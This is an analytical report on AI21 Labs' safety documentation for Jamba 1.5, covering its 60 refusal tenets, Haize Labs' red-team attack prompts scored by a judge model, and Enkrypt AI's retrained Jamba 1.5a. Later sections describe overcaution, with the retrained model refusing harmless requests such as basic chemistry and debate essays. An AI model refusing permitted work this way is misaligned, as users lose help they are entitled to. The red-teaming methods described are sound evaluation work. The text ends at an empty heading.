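# AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Report, Model Cards and AI Code of Conduct

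## What AI21 published with Jamba 1.5, and what the report says about safety

Jamba 1.5 is a pair of large language models that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August 2024. Both are open-weight, so anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run them on their own machines. The accompanying technical report, the Jamba Team's *Jamba-1.5* (2024), has a short section on safety. AI21 says there that it has written 60 rules of conduct for its models and arranged them under the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

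AI21 built the models for businesses. Its announcement post, *The Jamba 1.5 Open Model Family*, says large businesses care most about resource efficiency, quality, speed and the ability to solve critical tasks, a list that does not include safety. The intended uses include summarizing long documents and running customer support chatbots. Customers could use the models through AI21's own platform or through Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, or pay AI21 to train a custom version and install it privately.

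Jamba 1.5 Mini has 52 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), of which 12 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion, of which 94 billion are active. Both models can take in 256,000 tokens at once, about the length of a very long novel. The name is short for "Joint Attention and Mamba", after the models' two kinds of layer. Transformer layers, the standard design, use attention to compare each token with every earlier one, which works well but takes more memory as the text grows. Mamba layers keep a running summary of fixed size. Jamba 1.5 has seven Mamba layers for every Transformer layer, which saves memory. With a full context, Jamba 1.5 Large needs 9 gigabytes of memory for earlier text, according to the report, compared with 80 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

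### The documents and their dates

Six documents bear on the safety of these models. They appeared over about eight months.

- The report, which AI21 posted on 22 August 2024. Most of it concerns design, training and benchmark results. Section 7 covers alignment and safety.
- Two model cards, one for each model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model card describes a model and its use, and these went up with the weights.
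- The Jamba Open Model License, the agreement that governs use of the weights, also from August 2024.
- The AI Code of Conduct, a white paper with the full title AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*. It contains the 60 rules, the test method and the scores.
- A paper from April 2025 on Jamba 1.5a, a version of Jamba 1.5 Mini that another firm, Enkrypt AI, retrained for safety.

The AI Code of Conduct is undated. It links to the report for details of training, so AI21 must have finished this version after 22 August 2024. AI21 also described the 60 rules in a post on the OECD's website, *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct*. The OECD's listing page, *AI Risk & Accountability*, dates that post to 19 December 2024, which is the nearest thing to a publication date for the code. People who downloaded the models at release could read AI21's statement that the rules existed,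 but they could not read the rules.

### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code

The OECD's member governments adopted the AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Five of the principles concern values. AI21 sums them up roughly as follows:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: trustworthy AI should add to the prosperity of individuals, society and the planet.
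- Human-centered values and fairness: AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards to keep society fair.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results.
- Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work safely and securely throughout their lifetimes, and someone should keep assessing the risks.
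- Accountability: the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate an AI system should answer for its proper functioning.

The headings here are from 2019. *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct* explains that AI21 began its work before the update and planned to adopt the new categories later. In AI21's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the second heading is now "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy".

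AI21 also invokes the Hiroshima Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Coinspeaker's *G7 Nations Forge Ahead with AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reported that G7 members expected to agree on the code on 30 October 2023. *AI for Good*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the code as voluntary for companies. The code is part of a larger G7 programme. A chart in the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, shows it beside a set of guiding principles, with both leading to a reporting framework.

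AI21 took part in an OECD task force that was developing a way to monitor how organizations apply the Hiroshima code. Neither the report nor the AI Code of Conduct describes what AI21 contributed. AI21 gives this role as its reason for organizing its rules around the OECD AI Principles, but the connection is loose because the Hiroshima code and the OECD principles are separate texts. AI21's participation also doesn't mean that the OECD reviewed the Jamba models. The reporting framework relies on companies' own accounts of their practices, and AI21 filed its account in March 2025.

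### Section 7 of the report

Section 7 is only a few paragraphs long. It begins by stating AI21's aim of transparency between how a model behaves and what the customer expects. The models follow a "business code of conduct" unless a customer changes the default. AI21 says it drew this code from its work with industry standards bodies and think tanks and from direct experience with customers.

Customers can then change the model's behavior by training it further, writing a system message (standing instructions placed before every user request), or wording requests more carefully. The code is therefore a default that a company could make stricter or looser. Because the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can do the same, and AI21 has no technical way to prevent someone from training the default away.

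AI21's report then gives four objectives for the code:

- align the model's behavior and output with company values and "normative business decorum"
- state the intended behavior clearly, so that errors are easy to notice
- work with customers and map the behavior to their best practices
- keep gathering feedback, in order to monitor and improve behavior.

These are mostly objectives for a supplier dealing with its clients. The report does not define "business decorum", and different industries would presumably define it differently. An outsider could most readily hold AI21 to the second objective, but would need the list of rules, which the report does not include. The objectives do not mention people who are neither AI21's customers nor their staff, such as someone about whom a model writes something false, so any protection for them has to come from the rules.

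AI21 calls these rules tenets. It wrote tenets, with examples, for each of the first four OECD principles, and says they "can be used to train/align and test for compliance". Neither this wording nor the report's account of training makes clear whether AI21 had used them this way on Jamba 1.5. The report gives four notable examples of the artificial training data AI21 generated: questions about tables, questions about documents, using software tools, and following detailed instructions. None of these concerns refusing requests. Only the AI Code of Conduct discusses using the tenets in training.

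The fifth principle, accountability, has no tenets because AI21 assigns it to the company rather than to its models. This is sensible, since the OECD principle concerns organisations and individuals, and a language model cannot answer to a regulator or compensate anybody. AI21's evidence of its own accountability is weaker. It cites its dealings with the OECD, its participation in two Stanford projects that assess models and their developers, a high place in a transparency ranking, and documents like the report itself. These are all forms of disclosure, which helps outsiders hold the company to account but does not commit it to anything when a model fails. In Section 7, AI21 names no one responsible for the models' conduct and gives the public no way to complain.

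At the end of the section, AI21 says it has 60 tenets, phrased as behavior for the models to avoid. It promises to publish the full list, which it did in the AI Code of Conduct.

### The two safety scores

The report's only safety measurements are its RealToxicity and TruthfulQA scores, which are the last two rows of a table of general benchmark results.

| Model | RealToxicity (lower is better) | TruthfulQA (higher is better) |
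|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 8.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 50.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 6.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not given | 60.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | not given | 50.4 |

RealToxicity is short for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Samuel Gehman and colleagues took from the web and published in 2020. The model being tested continues each opening, and an automatic classifier rates how toxic (roughly, how rude or hateful) the continuation is. The table shows the average rating.

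TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as one about the effects of cracking your knuckles. A model that has learned the misconception from its training text will tend to repeat it. In one version of the benchmark the model writes its own answer, and in others it chooses from a list. AI21 says it gave the models no worked examples but doesn't say which version it used, which readers would need to know before comparing these scores with others.

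The Jamba Team concludes that the models' safety metrics are similar to those in the literature. The TruthfulQA results support this. Mini scores slightly higher than both models of its size, and Large scores between the two models of its size. For toxicity, the table compares Mini only with Gemma 2 9B, a difference of 0.1 points, and compares Large with no other model. AI21's model card for Large repeats the four Jamba scores without any from other models, so someone who reads only the card cannot tell whether Large's toxicity score of 6.7 is good.

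Neither benchmark tests whether the models follow the tenets. Each tenet requires the model to refuse requests for a certain kind of content, so a test has to include such a request and check whether the model complies. RealToxicity measures how often a model becomes abusive, without being asked to, while continuing ordinary web text. A model with a low average might still write a harassing letter if a user asked for one. TruthfulQA consists of sincere questions that call for true answers, whereas the tenet on deception concerns users who want something deceptive. A model could correctly identify a rumor as false and still write a persuasive article supporting it. Other tenets, such as the one against posing as a doctor, have no counterpart in either benchmark. Bad scores would have been a warning sign, since the tenets forbid toxic and inaccurate content, but good scores are very little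 evidence that the models refuse the requests the tenets cover.

Both benchmarks use inputs of about a sentence, while AI21 markets Jamba 1.5 for its handling of very long ones. Performance falls somewhat as the input grows. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, Mini drops from 95.7 at 4,000 tokens to 86.1 at 256,000, and Large from 96.7 to 93.9. The report has no data on whether the models also become less likely to refuse a harmful request when it comes at the end of several hundred pages.

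The report gives no results by tenet, which AI21 published later in the AI Code of Conduct. The report also contains no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give real help to someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. The closest it comes is a general measure of scientific knowledge called GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. Mini scores 32.3 and Large 36.9, where guessing would yield 25. These scores suggest that neither model had much scientific expertise, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't replace a direct test. Direct testing is particularly important for open weights because AI21 cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

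AI21 is unlikely to fill these gaps now. In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and announced that it would stop selling language models to concentrate on Maestro, its system for managing AI agents, according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that development of the Jamba models would also halt. Gilad (2026) counted four changes of business focus and noted the departure of the third founder, Amnon Shashua, in the introduction to *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, a 5 November 2026 interview with the founders Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen.

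## Turning the OECD principles into 60 rules for a model

AI21 wrote the AI Code of Conduct in response to requests from customers. Many of them, according to AI21, already had a code of conduct for employees and wanted a language model that followed the same principles. Such codes don't prevent all bad behavior, but they show when someone has strayed from what the company expects, and AI21 wanted its tenets to do the same for a model.

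### How AI21 wrote the tenets

The OECD AI Principles are too general to test a model against. For example, nobody can tell from a chatbot's answer whether it promotes inclusive growth. AI21's post on the OECD's website, *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct*, describes breaking them down into explicit instructions. The method is to think of kinds of content that would violate a principle and write a tenet for each, beginning "Reject requests to generate content that". The principle of inclusive growth and well-being, for example, yields one tenet on content that challenges a person's right to work and another on content that challenges the right to education, healthcare or a basic standard of living. AI21 doesn't explain these choices, but the reasoning is presumably that people who lack these things cannot share in a society's prosperity.

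AI21 chose this format because its researchers and data scientists found that training worked best with short, simple expectations about behavior to avoid. It gives no comparison with longer rules, or with rules about behavior to encourage, to support this. AI21 acknowledges that the individual tenets are broad and says they work together to set an overall standard.

None of the 60 tenets requires the model to help anyone, so a model that refused every request would obey them all. The tenets also have no exceptions or order of priority, so they give no guidance when two of them conflict or when a harmless request happens to match the wording. For example, one tenet covers content that contains "personal, private or confidential information", and many of the files a company might ask the model to summarize contain such information.

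Some of the tenets may not have started from the OECD principles. In early 2024 AI21 disclosed the instructions for an outside firm that evaluated an earlier model, Jurassic-2, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published them in *AI21 Labs* (2024). The evaluators were to look for Western bias, political bias, socio-economic bias, conspiracy theories and deceptive answers, all of which have close counterparts among the tenets. AI21 probably sorted some existing concerns under the OECD headings and wrote other rules to go with them. That approach is reasonable, and it would explain why several tenets fit their headings poorly.

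### The list

The table shows how the tenets divide among the four principles. Each example completes the sentence "Reject requests to generate content that...", and "you" means the model.

| OECD principle | Tenets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 20 | challenges a person's right to work; is deceptive or inaccurate; could be considered politically divisive; carries a bias toward Western culture |
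| Human-centered values and fairness | 16 | could be considered racist; could be considered condescending; challenges the idea of justice |
| Transparency and explainability | 9 | makes you appear to be a human; suggests you are conscious; presents as coming from a human financial advisor |
| Robustness, security and safety | 15 | is unlawful; could be considered toxic; contains or builds on existing conspiracy theories; may suggest a desire for control or power |

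AI21's printed lists contain only 59 tenets, because the one under human-centered values stops at 15. The missing tenet, on content "that could be considered to support illegal activity", appears only in the table of test results for that principle. Anyone who copies only the lists into their own rules will miss it.

The numbering is also inconsistent. "Tenet 1" is the heading for the whole group of 20 rules on inclusive growth in the AI Code of Conduct, but the single rule on the right to work in the post on the OECD's website. Citing a tenet by its wording is safer.

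### How well the tenets match the principles

The OECD principles mostly place duties on organizations and the systems they run, while the tenets mostly govern what a model may write. The transparency principle shows the difference. AI21 has translated half of it well, the part about letting people know they are dealing with an AI system. Five tenets require the model to refuse requests that would have it pass as a human, or imply that it has a body, feelings, consciousness or a relationship with the user. AI21 noted in its Hiroshima framework report that its terms of use also forbid customers to mislead people about whether they are interacting with a model.

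No tenet covers the other half, letting people challenge the results. A bank that uses Jamba 1.5 to help assess loan applications would have to set up its own way for applicants to appeal. Similarly, the robustness principle calls for someone to keep assessing and managing risks, but its 15 tenets are about toxic, threatening or unlawful content and the like. AI21 says that basing the tenets on the OECD principles supports organizations "with their compliance efforts". It may help, but a company that deploys the model still has to do most of the compliance work itself.

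AI21 put several tenets under surprising principles. The rules on slavery, free speech, voting and education resemble articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, yet they are under inclusive growth, even though the next principle mentions human rights. The tenet on stereotypes is under transparency. Posing as a financial advisor also falls under transparency, while posing as a doctor or an attorney falls under robustness. AI21 reports an average score for each principle, so its transparency score partly reflects how the models handle stereotypes.

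The 60 tenets also overlap a lot, so they cover fewer than 60 distinct topics. Separate tenets cover content that is "politically divisive", "divisive" and "antagonistic". Two protect free expression, one covers sexist content, and another covers discrimination based on gender.

Some serious harms have no tenet of their own. The list doesn't mention sexual content, child safety, suicide, biological or chemical weapons, or cyberattacks. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent would still fall under several general tenets, such as those on unlawful content and threats to humans. But a tester using such broad wording might not think to ask about nerve agents, and a customer cannot tell from the list whether anyone tested for them. AI21 later used more specific categories. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, which covers the successor model Jamba 1.6, the company lists insecure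 code and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats among the risks it evaluates.

Two tenets concern the power of AI, one covering content that may suggest a desire for control or power and the other covering content that may suggest humans should not be in control. Both apply to what the model writes, but a system that took power from people would do so mainly through its actions. Jamba 1.5 can call software tools, and no tenet requires it to stay within the access a user has granted. The tenet on human control also doesn't specify what humans should control. Taken literally, it would stop the model from helping an engineer argue that a train's automatic brakes should override the driver.

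### An example: the voting age

Suppose a teacher preparing a classroom debate asks a Jamba chatbot to argue for raising the voting age to 21. This is realistic, since AI21 told Stanford that Educa Edtech, an online education provider, uses Jamba 1.6 for its chatbots.

The tenet on content that "challenges a person's right to vote or participate in government" most clearly rules out the argument that people aged 18 to 20 should lose that right. The tenet on politically divisive content also applies, and the one on ageist content probably does.

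Refusing to set out one side of a lawful public debate, however, would work against the value protected by the tenet on content that challenges a person's right to free thought, opinion and expression. A refusal alone wouldn't break the tenet, which limits only what the model writes. The model would break it by going on to say that nobody should be allowed to argue for a higher voting age.

The model would have less reason to refuse the opposite request, because lowering the voting age to 16 takes the vote away from nobody. The main objection would be that the subject is divisive. A model that gave weight to the tenet on voting could therefore help one side of the class and refuse the other. A narrower rule, such as one against false information about who may vote or where, would protect elections without this side effect.

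AI21's answer to such objections is that the tenets are a starting point. It expects customers to add tenets and to tighten or loosen existing ones, most easily by editing the system message. An education company could drop the rule on divisive content that a bank could keep. This is a fair answer for businesses with the staff to review 60 rules and notice which ones will cause trouble.

It works less well for behavior AI21 has already trained into the model, since an instruction to allow debate essays may not fully reverse a habit of refusing them. Further training is more thorough. *Jamba 1.5a Whitepaper* (Boettcher, 2025) describes a method companies can use to build their own code into a model's weights.

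AI21 also calls the code a living document, but Jamba's development has reportedly halted, so customers will probably have to update the code themselves.

### Accountability through transparency

Accountability is the only OECD principle without tenets. AI21 relies mainly on transparency and on engagement with customers, regulators and independent third parties to meet it. The AI Code of Conduct also promises "a clear path for redress", but the only step it describes is adding the request and the model's answer to the training examples to improve future behavior, which does not help people the model has already harmed.

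The transparency claim is easier to check because the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the index.

| Edition | AI21 model | AI21's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Jurassic-2 | 75 | 58 |
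| December 2025 | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 41 |

No edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers Jamba 1.5. The Jamba 1.5 report cites AI21's second-place ranking from May 2024, but AI21 earned it with Jurassic-2, an older model whose weights it had not released. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists AI21 among the three top scorers, after the BigCode group and the German company Aleph Alpha, an order that would fit a tie for second place.

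The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* singled out AI21's rise from 25 to 75 as a dramatic improvement. Both scores are for the same model. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports and let them disclose new facts during the process. AI21 published its first model card for Jurassic-2 as part of that process. New disclosures made up roughly half of AI21's points, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

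The extra information helped outsiders, but a high score doesn't mean the answers are reassuring. AI21 earned one point for saying that it had not filtered harmful content out of Jurassic-2's training data. It earned another for saying that no data augmentation was involved, although elsewhere in the same submission it described outside organizations working on augmentation.

In the 2025 edition, AI21 came third of 13 companies, behind IBM, which scored 95, and Writer. AI21's score fell from 75 to 66, but the researchers had changed many of the indicators, so the drop alone doesn't show that the company had become more secretive. It did disclose less on some subjects. AI21 had reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training Jurassic-2, but reported none of these for Jamba 1.6. It had also given the size of Jurassic-2's training data, 1.2 trillion tokens. When Stanford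 asked for the size of Jamba 1.6's training data, AI21 gave the number of parameters in the models instead.

The 34 points that AI21 missed fall mostly into four areas:

- training data, including its size, its subject matter and the names of companies that licensed data to AI21
- the computing power, time, energy and money that went into training
- actual use, including the number of queries, the outside products built on the model and how often AI21 enforces its use policy
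- safety testing, including the material that outsiders would need to repeat the tests and the measured effect of safety training on Jamba 1.6.

The gap in safety testing most weakens AI21's claim to accountability. AI21 says in its AI Code of Conduct that it makes its malicious test prompts available for everyone to inspect. But when Stanford asked for the prompts and code behind the risk tests of Jamba 1.6, AI21 pointed to articles about its work with two testing firms, Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI. The reviewers found that the articles didn't contain enough to reproduce the results. AI21 had paid both firms as consultants, and it also lost a point for not disclosing the terms, such as how much control it had over the analysis and the release of results.

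Some of the points AI21 did earn are weak evidence of accountability. It received four for stating that it has:

- no bug bounty, meaning payments to outsiders who report flaws
- no formal policy on how outsiders should disclose flaws
- no formal commitment not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith
- no formal whistleblower policy.

The index measures disclosure, so it gives credit for admitting these things, but they are shortcomings in a test of accountability. AI21 does have an email address for reporting misuse and security incidents, and it promises to acknowledge reports within 72 hours, but it doesn't publish the outcomes.

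In the report it filed under the OECD's Hiroshima framework in March 2025, AI21 says it has a dedicated risk team that keeps a log of reported issues, and that employees receive regular training on risk management. The company confirms that it offers no rewards for reporting flaws and says it instead hires outside experts to test its models.

Much of the rest is repetition. One long paragraph about the tenets and the attack prompts appears, word for word, as the answer to three questions:

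- how AI21 promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias
- what research or investment it is pursuing to reduce social, economic and environmental risks
- what research or investment it is pursuing to increase social, economic and environmental benefits.

The paragraph is partly relevant to the first question, though it describes testing a model and doesn't cover the quality of the training data. It doesn't answer the other two. AI21 answers five more questions with slightly altered versions of a second stock paragraph, about publishing research and talking to competitors. One of these questions is whether AI21 reports incidents publicly, and AI21 doesn't answer yes or no. Someone comparing suppliers would learn little from these parts of the filing.

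AI21 also cites each disclosure exercise as support in the other. It tells the OECD that its work with Stanford validates its commitment to accountability, and it tells Stanford that it identifies and discusses risks through regular meetings with the OECD, its testing firms and selected customers. When Stanford asked which government bodies it works with to evaluate models after release, AI21 named only the OECD, which has no power to regulate companies.

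## Testing the models against the rules, and reading the scores

AI21 tested Jamba 1.5 by sending the models requests designed to make them break the tenets and having another language model rate the answers. It used the results for further training and for the published scores. AI21 describes this work in the AI Code of Conduct and in its post on the OECD's website, *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, but the two accounts differ on some points that matter for reading the scores.

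### How the test worked

Testing and training formed a loop:

1. Researchers at Haize Labs generated 1,000 attack prompts for each of the 60 tenets. An attack prompt is a request written to tempt the model into producing what the tenet forbids.
2. The Jamba model answered the prompts.
3. A judge model, meaning a language model that rates another model's answers, gave each answer a violation score from 1 (no violation of the tenet) to 10 (extreme violation).
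4. Answers that complied with the tenet became positive examples for the next round of training. People reviewed the answers that violated it, and AI21 used these as negative feedback.
5. The loop started again with the retrained model, until its behavior reached the level AI21 wanted.

AI21 prints three attack prompts with their answers, all for the tenet on claiming capabilities superior to humans'. The prompts use stray symbols, archaic English or a fill-in-the-blanks format to try to confuse the model. In the answer that scored 10, the model boasts of surpassing human understanding. In the answer that scored 5, it agrees that it processes data faster than people, then lists its limitations at length. In the answer that scored 1, it declines to explain how it would manipulate people.

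The score measures how plainly an answer breaks a tenet, so a silly boast can get the same 10 as an answer that encourages violence. The answer that scored 5 is fairly modest, and many businesses would be happy with it. A mean near 5 therefore doesn't mean the model does something harmful half the time. But AI21 gives no examples for the more serious tenets, where a mid-scale answer could be a real problem.

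### The judge model

AI21 doesn't name the judge model. It says it used several judge prompts to assess the answers from different perspectives, but it publishes only one template and doesn't explain how it combined the ratings. The template includes the answer and the tenet but not the attack prompt, which is a weakness because the meaning of an answer often depends on the request. For example, "Yes, that would work" could be harmless or harmful, depending on the question.

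AI21 also publishes no comparison between the judge's ratings and human ones. As it describes the loop, people reviewed only answers already counted as violations, so a violation the judge missed would have gone back into training as a good example.

AI21 also doesn't make clear whether refusals count toward the scores. It writes that the model either refuses or provides a response "that is then scored", which suggests AI21 didn't score refusals. But its example of a response that scores 1 is a refusal. If the means cover only the prompts the model answered, a model that refused nine out of ten prompts could still have a mean above 5.

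### Haize Labs' role

AI21 calls Haize Labs an independent organisation in *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, but Haize Labs announced in December 2024 that it had "partnered with AI21 Labs to align" Jamba with businesses' needs. Haize Labs therefore wrote the test and also helped improve the models being tested, which is normal for a consultant but isn't an independent audit.

The AI Code of Conduct mentions only one set of 60,000 prompts, for both the training loop and the final scores. AI21 doesn't say that it held any prompts back for the final test. If it didn't, the scores probably make the models look better than they are, since the models may handle familiar attacks better than new ones. AI21's Hiroshima framework filing mentions "thousands" of attack prompts for each tenet, so a larger collection may exist, but it doesn't mention a separate test set either.

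### The training loop and the technical report

AI21 calls the loop part of "pre-training", which normally means the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Teaching a model to refuse requests at that stage would be odd, because it doesn't yet reliably answer them. Later in the AI Code of Conduct, AI21 credits the results to both pre-training and post-training, the stage when a model learns to follow instructions.

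The technical report mentions no such loop. Post-training in *Jamba-1.5* consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them synthetic. This method could use the compliant answers, but it can't learn directly from bad ones. The Jamba Team says that PPO and DPO, two methods that can learn from bad answers, improve alignment, but doesn't say it used them.

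By contrast, Stanford CRFM reports that AI21, in later answers to Stanford, listed "safety alignment" as a separate stage of training and said it used DPO. These answers mainly concern Jamba 1.6, although AI21 gave the model date as 22 August 2024, the date of the Jamba 1.5 report. The Jamba Team may have left the safety work out of that report because it was about design and performance. Either way, AI21 has published no scores from before the loop, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the loop made.

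### The system message

After training, AI21 wrote a system message to improve the models' behavior further. The message begins with a line about professionalism and restates the first four OECD principles. It then lists, in shortened form, the kinds of content the tenets cover. When a user asks for such content, the model should warn the user and ask for clarification. It should refuse only if the user still asks for the content in reply.

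This is gentler than the tenets, which require the model to reject such requests outright. Users with a good reason can explain it, though others can invent an excuse. The teacher who wants an essay on the voting age could say that it is for a class debate. But the message, read strictly, would still require a refusal, because the teacher would still be asking for politically divisive content.

Requests for clarification also suit a chatbot better than an automated process. If a company uses Jamba to summarize documents overnight, nobody is there to answer them, and the company may find a warning in the morning instead of a summary.

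AI21 describes a test in which each attack prompt gets one answer. It doesn't report how the models respond if the user replies, so the scores don't show whether the models eventually refuse.

### The scores

The table gives the mean violation scores from the AI Code of Conduct. Lower is better.

| OECD principle | Tenets | Mini | Mini with system message | Large | Large with system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
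| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 20 | 5.571 | 5.143 | 6.134 | 5.122 |
| Human-centered values and fairness | 16 | 5.318 | 4.920 | 5.693 | 4.916 |
| Transparency and explainability | 9 | 5.951 | 5.676 | 6.152 | 5.671 |
| Robustness, security and safety | 15 | 5.123 | 4.767 | 5.682 | 4.771 |
| Overall | 60 | 5.449 | 5.070 | 5.906 | 5.062 |
| AI21's target | | 6.000 | 5.000 | 6.000 | 5.000 |

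Both models met the target for use without the system message but missed the target for use with it by 0.06 or 0.07 points. AI21 prints the scores next to the targets but doesn't mention the miss. A miss that small hardly matters in practice, and the choice of target matters more. AI21 says it balanced the safety training against results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and as a result accepted violation scores of 6 to 7 in some cases.

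Without the message, Large does worse than Mini under every principle. With it, they perform almost equally, so leaving it out hurts Large's results more than Mini's. AI21 doesn't explain why. Large may be better at following the message, since it also scores higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions (81.5 against 75.8 in the technical report).

Transparency is the weakest area throughout, and the message helps least there. Anyone planning a public chatbot should test whether users can get it to claim to be human.

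The overall score is a plain average over the 60 tenets. For Mini without the message:

(20 × 5.571 + 16 × 5.318 + 9 × 5.951 + 15 × 5.123) / 60 = 5.449

AI21's summary table lists Mini's robustness score as 5.153, but its detailed table lists it as 5.123. Only 5.123 produces the published overall score, so 5.153 is probably a typo. The formula also gives the 20 tenets on inclusive growth more than twice the total weight of the nine on transparency. If the four principles counted equally, Mini's score with the message would rise from 5.070 to 5.127.

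### What the averages hide

A mean doesn't show how many answers were severe violations. Mini's 5.449 could come from answers that all scored 5 or 6, or from answers that scored 1 about half the time and 10 the rest of the time. Most businesses would find the second pattern unacceptable. AI21 doesn't publish the spread of the scores or the share of answers above any threshold.

No answer can score more than 10, so at least 9% of Mini's scored answers must have been above 5 for its mean to reach 5.449. The minimum is 18% for Large, and just over 1% for both models with the system message. The real shares are almost certainly higher, because these minimums assume that every answer above 5 scored 10 and every other answer scored exactly 5.

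*Trustworthy AI for the enterprise* contradicts this, saying that the researchers kept resubmitting answers until none scored above 5. If that were so, no mean could be above 5, but all four overall means are. It also gives the scale as 0 to 10, while the published judge template uses 1 to 10. The AI Code of Conduct is the better source for both points because it contains the template and the results.

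Averages by principle can hide a weak tenet in the same way. With the system message, both models score below 5 on human-centered values, yet one of the 16 tenets in that group averages more than 7.4 for both. Across all 60 tenets, the means range from about 2.1 to 8.0. A company with a particular concern should therefore look up the individual tenet in AI21's detailed tables.

AI21 gives no scores for other companies' models, so readers cannot tell from its results whether Jamba 1.5 is safer than its competitors. It also reports no test with harmless requests. A model could lower its violation score by refusing more requests of every kind, and the violation test would not show whether it was refusing harmless ones. AI21's check on MMLU wouldn't show much about this either, because exam questions seldom give a model a reason to refuse.

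### Jamba 1.5a

Refusals increased in Jamba 1.5a, Enkrypt AI's retrained version of Mini. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025), by AI21's chief AI policy officer, describes the method and results. Enkrypt AI attacked Mini to find its weaknesses, then generated 690 training prompts aimed at them. It added these to a general set of more than 50,000.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better and the other as worse. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In the two examples Boettcher prints, the better answer is a stock apology that names a forbidden category and invites the user to ask something else. Pairs like these teach a model to refuse but not to offer a useful alternative.

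Enkrypt AI then compared the new model with the original and with other companies' models. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* explains that each score is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 61.67 | 14.44 | 39.44 | 12.78 |
| Toxicity | 13.64 | 2.73 | 2 | 0.55 |
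| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 | 24.44 | 46.67 |
| CBRN threats | 14 | 10.33 | 8 | 7.33 |
| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 | 86.3 | 87.08 |

Results on harmful content and toxicity improved a lot. Results on bias hardly changed, and more than four in five bias attacks still succeeded. The other models do no better on bias, which suggests that either the test is very strict or these companies share the problem.

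Jamba 1.5a rose from 80th to 11th place on Enkrypt AI's leaderboard of more than 125 models. Boettcher concludes that it beats GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use. The individual scores don't support this very well. Claude 3 Haiku does better than Jamba 1.5a on four of the five tests, all except bias, and GPT-4o mini does better on three. Enkrypt AI describes its overall risk score as an average, but a plain average of the five results is 31 or 32 for all three models. The published risk scores are 22 for Jamba 1.5a, 26 for Claude 3 Haiku and 31 for GPT-4o mini, and Boettcher doesn't explain why they differ from the plain averages.

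Enkrypt AI did both the training and the testing, so the test attacks may resemble the ones it trained the model to refuse. Enkrypt AI's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025) says the firm aligned the model with AI21's code of conduct, but the firm's five tests come from general industry lists of AI risks, not the code's 60 tenets. A violation score of 5.449 and an attack success rate of 14.44% measure different things, and neither company has published scores for Jamba 1.5a on the tenets.

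The drawback is that Jamba 1.5a refuses more requests than Mini. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Mini wholly or partly refused 15 (3%) and Jamba 1.5a refused 51 (10.2%). Most were partial refusals, in which the model adds a disclaimer and gives a more general answer. Complete refusals rose from 0.8% to 2.6%.

Boettcher presents these refusals as safeguards working as intended, but some look like mistakes. Jamba 1.5a refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, which is basic chemistry. It refused to show how one user of a Linux server could steal another's password, though an administrator needs to understand such an attack to prevent it. It also declined to write a persuasive case against the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare for a debate exercise, though that refusal fits AI21's tenet on politically divisive content.

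Refusals more than tripled, but the Arena Hard score fell only from 43.4 to 42.9, so a buyer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen little sign of the change. The scores in Boettcher's paper are not comparable with those in the technical report, which gives the original Mini 46.1 on the same benchmark.

### A test by an outside firm

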